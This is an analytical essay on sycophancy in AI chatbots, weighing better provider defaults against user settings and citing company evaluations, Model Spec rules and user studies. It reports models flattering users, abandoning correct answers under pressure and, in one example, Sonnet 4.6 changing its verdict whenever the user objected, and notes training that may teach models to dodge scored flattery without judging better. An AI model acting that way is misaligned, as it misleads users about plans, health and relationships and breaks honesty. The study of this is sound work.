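The example assumes that all users are equally active and start with the same rate of sycophancy. If those who adopted the instruction were three times as active as everyone else, they would receive about 14% of the sycophantic answers, and the instruction would cut the total by 6.8%. If they were equally active but started with half the rate of sycophancy, perhaps because they asked neutral questions, the cut would be only 1.3%. Changing the default would reduce the total more than the instruction in all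 of these cases.

A count of answers also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. A hundred unearned compliments on emails may do less harm than one approval of the dog-grooming van.

A provider's mistakes also reach everyone, and people who never open the settings are stuck with them. The invented model from earlier praises 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. If a new default cuts its praise for bad plans by a fifth, to 64%, and praise for good plans stays the same, discrimination (D) rises from 0.15 to 0.31. If praise for good plans also falls by 16 points, D does not change. Over a million verdicts, half of them on good plans, the model would then stop praising 80,000 good plans as well as 80,000 bad ones.

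### The evidence for each premise

Few users probably change their settings, though the evidence is indirect. The exact share matters little here, because the instruction in the example is the worse option if fewer than 40% of users adopt it.

No direct evidence shows that the people flattery could harm most are the least likely to change their settings. Testing this would require data linking users' settings to circumstances such as isolation or distress. Still, some findings make the idea plausible. Noshin and colleagues found that some Reddit users who were isolated or dealing with trauma valued ChatGPT's affirmation, which gives them little reason to switch it off. Anthropic found that some people consulted Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22% of those seeking guidance mentioned looking for support elsewhere, although others may have done so too.

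However, OpenAI and MIT's study of heavy voice users found no meaningful difference in emotional use between people with and without custom instructions. Distress can also motivate someone to customise a chatbot, as it may have for the Reddit user who taught ChatGPT to imitate a therapist.

The case for defaults holds even without this premise. Suppose people at risk are unusually keen to change their settings, so that the 5% who adopt the instruction suffer 30% of all the harm. Halving the harm to them would reduce total harm by 15%, less than the 20% from the new default if harm falls in proportion to sycophancy. The premise matters more for fairness, since a remedy that misses the people who need it most is worse than its average effect suggests.

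OpenAI's experience supports the claim that user controls only partly work. After the GPT-4o episode, it changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, says that system prompts are easy to modify but have a "more limited impact" than changes to post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Custom instructions appear to reach the model through the system prompt, so they are probably limited in the same way.

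Models may be getting better at following custom instructions. Simo acknowledged in November 2025 that these instructions had not always worked and that a personality could drift during a conversation, but said they would hold more reliably in GPT-5.1. Users would still need the skill to write a good instruction, and better defaults do not remove the need for skill either. Noshin and colleagues cite Kwik's *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), a paper on military AI, for the view that user training is essential because design alone cannot fully solve the problem.

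Providers can change the default, but some kinds of sycophancy may be harder to remove than others. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several families of models at successive stages of training. Emotional validation and indirect language rose sharply in every family at supervised fine-tuning, when models learn to imitate sample answers. Developers could therefore reduce both by choosing different samples. But the base models, which had only learned to predict text, already tended to accept a user's framing of a problem and to give up correct answers under pressure.

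This complicates the usual account that preference training causes the problem. It also suggests that a developer could easily remove "What a lovely idea" from a reply about the van without stopping the model from accepting that five dogs a day would pay for it. However, base models often write incoherent answers, which makes their scores less certain, so the researchers recalculated some scores without those answers.

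Small experiments suggest that a fix may need very little training data. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) adjusted only the neurons most strongly associated with sycophancy in two small Gemma models. This made the models less likely to prefer sycophantic responses on four sets of test questions. The largest commercial models may not respond as well to this method.

Overall, the evidence supports relying mainly on the default to provide candour. It does not show that the default is enough on its own, because a user may know things about their own needs that no provider can.

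### Whether defaults have improved

OpenAI and Anthropic both report large reductions in sycophancy. The Claude 4.5 figure below comes second-hand from an online research log, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), which cites Anthropic's announcement.

| Model | Compared with | What the company measured | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, main model | GPT-4o | Answers to prompts that could elicit sycophancy | Score fell from 0.145 to 0.052 |
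| GPT-5, thinking model | GPT-4o | The same | Score fell from 0.145 to 0.040 |
| GPT-5, main model | GPT-4o | A random sample of real answers | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users |
| Claude 4.5 models | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's Petri evaluation | 70–85% lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Relationship guidance | About half |

The figures from real answers matter most for the argument about defaults, because the improvement reached free users who may never have opened the settings menu. But OpenAI gave only relative changes. If GPT-4o had been sycophantic in a hypothetical 10% of its answers, a 69% reduction would leave 3.1%. The company also called these measurements preliminary.

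To train GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. A model trained this way may learn to avoid whatever gets scored as sycophantic, such as effusive praise, without judging users' ideas any better. If the later tests detected the same things, the improvement would look larger than it was.

Anthropic's guidance study describes in more detail how the company retrained Claude. Anthropic identified how users had pushed Claude into sycophantic answers about relationships, for example by criticising its first assessment or giving it a lot of one-sided detail. It built artificial conversations around these patterns and had Claude write two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the responses followed Claude's constitution.

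Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. The new models read the earlier answers as their own, which made it harder to change course. They were still less sycophantic than their predecessors, both about relationships and in personal guidance overall. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. Sonnet 4.6 kept changing its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

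Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because many other things change between models. The test conversations also came from people who had clicked a feedback button, so they may not represent ordinary use.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), a later OpenAI report, used 596 prompts to test how well the company's models followed its published rules. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%. These scores combine many subjects, so a model could improve overall without becoming less sycophantic. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, which may have raised its own score.

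OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations about emotional reliance. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, since constant validation can encourage dependence, but a model can discourage dependence and still overpraise a business plan.

Outside assessments are less favourable to the companies. In mid-2025, before GPT-5's release, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and was "somewhat concerned" about potential harm from misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3. After the release, the blogger Zvi wrote in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that the fast version of GPT-5 had changed, but he thought its sycophancy "still isn't great".

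The experiments described earlier also had mixed results. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the AI Security Institute's tests, but on the real conflicts that Cheng and colleagues collected, it sided with users about as often as a model instructed to do so.

These results are compatible if companies have removed obvious flattery faster than they have taught models to question a one-sided story. Defaults have improved, but the reported 69% or 75% would be a poor estimate of how much safer it is now to ask a chatbot about a quarrel.

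### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec treats avoiding sycophancy as a default, not a hard rule. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that some defaults are stronger than others. A model may drop a guideline, such as one about tone, when context suggests the user would prefer something else. It may drop a user-level default, such as truthfulness, only when explicitly told to, so that its treatment of facts does not "quietly drift based on vibes". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi lists the rule against sycophancy at the user level.

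Under these rules, the novelist who writes "It's finally finished!" has not given the model permission to call a weak book strong. An explicit request for nothing but praise presumably would. In OpenAI's own example, a user asks the model to roast them, and that request generally overrides the model's default against abuse.

The Model Spec also commits OpenAI itself to never using system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and to optimising answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or for time spent that doesn't benefit the user. These commitments matter because users can't see the system prompt and would struggle to detect a breach.

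Published rules do not guarantee good behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, cites the GPT-4o update as a case where a model did what OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the rules, teach behaviour that conflicts with them, or produce unexpected results in new situations. It describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its current models.

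Anthropic's constitution is stricter about honesty, since it forbids even white lies, but it also asks Claude to respect people's autonomy. A model that follows it should tell the receptionist about the winter gap in his budget but let him decide whether to resign.

Both companies write their own rules and can change them. A regulator could impose a standard, but limiting how often models agree with users would reward a contrarian model. A better standard would set a minimum value for D on work the developer had not seen, and limit how often the model could fault sound work. That would be practical for arithmetic and code, but much harder for advice about a marriage.

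### People want different things

Simo made the strongest case against relying on the default in her November 2025 essay. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, and OpenAI's research found that some wanted direct, neutral answers while others wanted empathy and conversation. Most wanted both at different times. She thought ChatGPT should appear in "millions of different ways", and that this was far better than OpenAI deciding how intelligence should sound for everyone. On this view, a firm default would impose one company's taste on people from many cultures, and presets are a reasonable compromise because many users prefer a simple choice to a page of settings.

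Much of this concerns style. One user may want to hear about the van's loss in a joke and another in a table, but the van loses £15 a day either way. A provider can offer both styles and still require the AI to give the same assessment.

Simo's essay also contains an argument against unlimited choice. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, but that this would clearly be a bad idea. She added that the people who are best for us also challenge us. If so, users may choose settings they would reject on reflection. Simo recognised this difficulty and said that where to draw the line was one of the central questions her company debated.

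Separating verdict from manner does not dispose of her objection entirely, because people can also reasonably differ over when they want to hear a doubt. Let *p* be the probability that a plan has a serious flaw, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Raising the doubt is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The receptionist could lose his £9,000 of savings if a flaw goes unmentioned, while a false alarm might lead him to spend £200 on checks, so he should want to hear about any flaw with a probability above about 2%. For someone who writes poems for pleasure, a missed flaw may do almost no harm, while a false alarm may spoil the hobby. If the false alarm does four times as much harm as the missed flaw, the threshold is 80%. These numbers are invented, but no single threshold suits both people.

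An assistant can still be honest with both of them by default. It can vary how readily it volunteers a doubt while giving the same answer to anyone who asks. It can also state how confident it is, so the user can decide how much a small risk matters.

### Validation during distress

Some people say ChatGPT's validation helped them through a crisis. One Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues credited it with saving their life and their children's. The user had at first assumed ChatGPT was just being agreeable, then told a therapist about the conversations. The therapist already had a plan for when the user recognised the domestic violence. The user also turned to ChatGPT for help with autistic meltdowns. A mental health practitioner praised GPT-4o for telling people it had taken courage to seek support.

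Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to eliminate sycophancy everywhere. Their evidence gives developers a serious reason to avoid a default that treats every distressed user's account as biased. A model that answered a report of abuse by asking what the user had done to provoke it could do great harm.

But much of the help these people describe was not sycophantic in the sense used here. It is reasonable to believe someone who accurately describes abuse, and to tell them that seeking help took courage. A model often cannot tell from one side of a story whether the account is accurate, but it can take a report of danger seriously and help the person find safety without judging everything the other person has done.

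Some people in the same forum discussions were harmed by validation. One pursued a project because ChatGPT encouraged it, then lost all motivation on realising that the praise was unreliable. Another, who had health anxiety, said the chatbot supplied illness statistics on request and left them stuck in a spiral. Like the favourable accounts, these are personal and cannot show which outcome is more common. They are a reason to keep comfort in the default while removing false reassurance.

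### Paternalism and coldness

A firmer default might also mean lectures for adults who have already made up their minds. One reader replied to Simo's essay that they wanted consistency from tools and pushback from people, and that a model's pushback could become paternalism when they were trying to get something done. Another described ChatGPT as something like a friend, said it had given them more patience with other people, and hoped OpenAI would favour adult autonomy.

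The February 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) makes as many of its instructions as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". But it also allows the assistant to push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's best interests.

One of the Model Spec's examples shows how a model can do both. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI's preferred answer mentions regulation and other challenges relevant to the user's goal, then writes the plan. OpenAI rejects an answer that questions the goal itself by first asking the user to justify the business ethically.

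A model can be candid without being paternalistic. It can tell a dog groomer that leasing a van would lose her money and, if she still wants to go ahead, help her read the lease. It becomes paternalistic if it refuses to help or repeats the warning in every message.

Coldness is easier to avoid. Isley and colleagues made a model more receptive without making it more deferential, so a provider can make its default both warm and candid. A company that removed warmth to save effort would give critics of firmer defaults a good argument.

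### Whether the market would punish candour

A company that accepts the case for candour might still fear losing customers, because participants in several of the experiments described earlier preferred validating chatbots to neutral or objective ones. The protest over GPT-4o showed that users can also object loudly and quickly.

The reader who considered ChatGPT a friend made this argument more sharply, warning that if responsible companies refuse to provide what people want, people will turn to less scrupulous ones, as the Little Mermaid turned to the sea witch when nobody else would help. A firmer default at OpenAI might then move the most vulnerable users to a worse product.

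The market does not always reward flattery, though. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked a chatbot less when it was more sycophantic than ordinary products, and some Reddit users moved from ChatGPT to Claude because they found it less sycophantic. OpenAI also released GPT-5 after finding that it flattered users much less than GPT-4o. This shows that a company can make such a change, but because GPT-5 differed in many other ways, it doesn't show what OpenAI lost by doing so.

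Companies can reduce the conflict by changing how they measure success. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. An A/B test could ask the receptionist in March, rather than straight after the conversation in September, whether the advice had been good. If he had run out of money by then, his rating would probably be more useful than his earlier thumbs-up. A standard for every provider would also help, because no company could then win customers by flattering them more than its rivals did.

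### A choice at sign-up

Providers could ask new users what kind of feedback they want. This would reach people who never open the settings and would answer Simo's objection better than a hidden menu does. But people often cannot say what they want from a product until they have used it. Noshin and colleagues therefore propose asking periodically during the first weeks, within ordinary conversations, and showing those who agree how to change their settings. The questions should not interrupt urgent requests or press people who are already satisfied.

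The wording would matter, because "Would you like honest feedback?" invites almost everyone to say yes, while "Would you like criticism?" sounds unpleasant. A provider could instead show two replies to the same flawed cover letter, one that leads with the problem and one that leads with a strength, and ask which the user prefers. Both should mention that the letter misspells the employer's name. The user would then choose the manner and order of the feedback without losing that information.

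### Defaults that vary with the subject

Noshin and colleagues also suggest that a model should be less agreeable when a decision has serious consequences, for example in health or diet. Before helping, it would explain the risks and point out any conflict with preferences the user expressed earlier. The subject of a request is a rough guide to the costs in the threshold formula, since missing a flaw usually does more harm in a medical decision than in a limerick.

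Simo proposed a different rule, with more empathy in conversations about health or relationships and more directness in search and copywriting. This conflicts with the proposal by Noshin and colleagues if a provider uses a single setting for agreeableness. Simo's rule would make the model more agreeable about relationships, where Anthropic found one of Claude's highest rates of sycophancy, while the proposal by Noshin and colleagues would make it less agreeable about health. A provider could satisfy both by controlling the model's tone separately from its judgements, so that it used its gentlest wording and most careful judgement in conversations about relationships.

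A model may misjudge what a conversation is about. A chat about leaving a job can turn into one about a marriage, and a request to polish an email may hide a decision to end a friendship. Such mistakes would do less damage if the model kept the same standard for its verdicts and varied only its wording and how readily it volunteers a doubt.

### Offering criticism at the right moment

A chatbot could also offer criticism when a user shares something they can still change. It might tell the novelist what works in her first chapter, then ask whether she wants to hear its most serious concern now or after she has celebrated. Answering would take her less effort than writing a custom instruction and would let her choose the timing.

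An offer of criticism could reach many more people than a setting. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot made the offer in every relevant conversation, 30% of users accepted, and accepting halved the sycophancy they encountered. Total sycophancy would then fall by 15%. But real users might soon tire of being asked, and some Reddit users already see ChatGPT's closing offers as a sign of people-pleasing. A model should therefore offer criticism rarely, and only when the criticism is specific.

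The offer would also be the wrong way to deliver an urgent warning. If the dog groomer is about to sign the lease, the model should tell her about the £15 loss without asking permission. It can wait for permission when the criticism will be just as useful next week.

### Limits on requested flattery

Providers could let users increase warmth freely but limit how far they can reduce candour. OpenAI already sets limits in a related area, even if users want otherwise. Under its rules for GPT-6 Astra, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, and OpenAI trains it not to engage in romantic roleplay with people believed to be under 18.

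A limit on flattery could depend on whether the user might act on a false belief. Someone who asks for an absurdly generous review of their limerick knows what they are getting, so companies don't need to prevent it. If a user asks for three good things about the van, the model can list three true ones. But if the user says "Tell me it will make money", the model should not state as fact that it will, however high the warmth settings are.

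The hardest case is a standing request such as "Always support my decisions". The user may have written it during a bad week and forgotten it by the time they ask about a loan. The model could follow the request in its tone and choice of emphasis, but still mention any serious problem the user has time to avoid. That would override the literal wording of an adult's instruction, so the provider should explain this limit in the settings, where users can read it before they rely on the feature.
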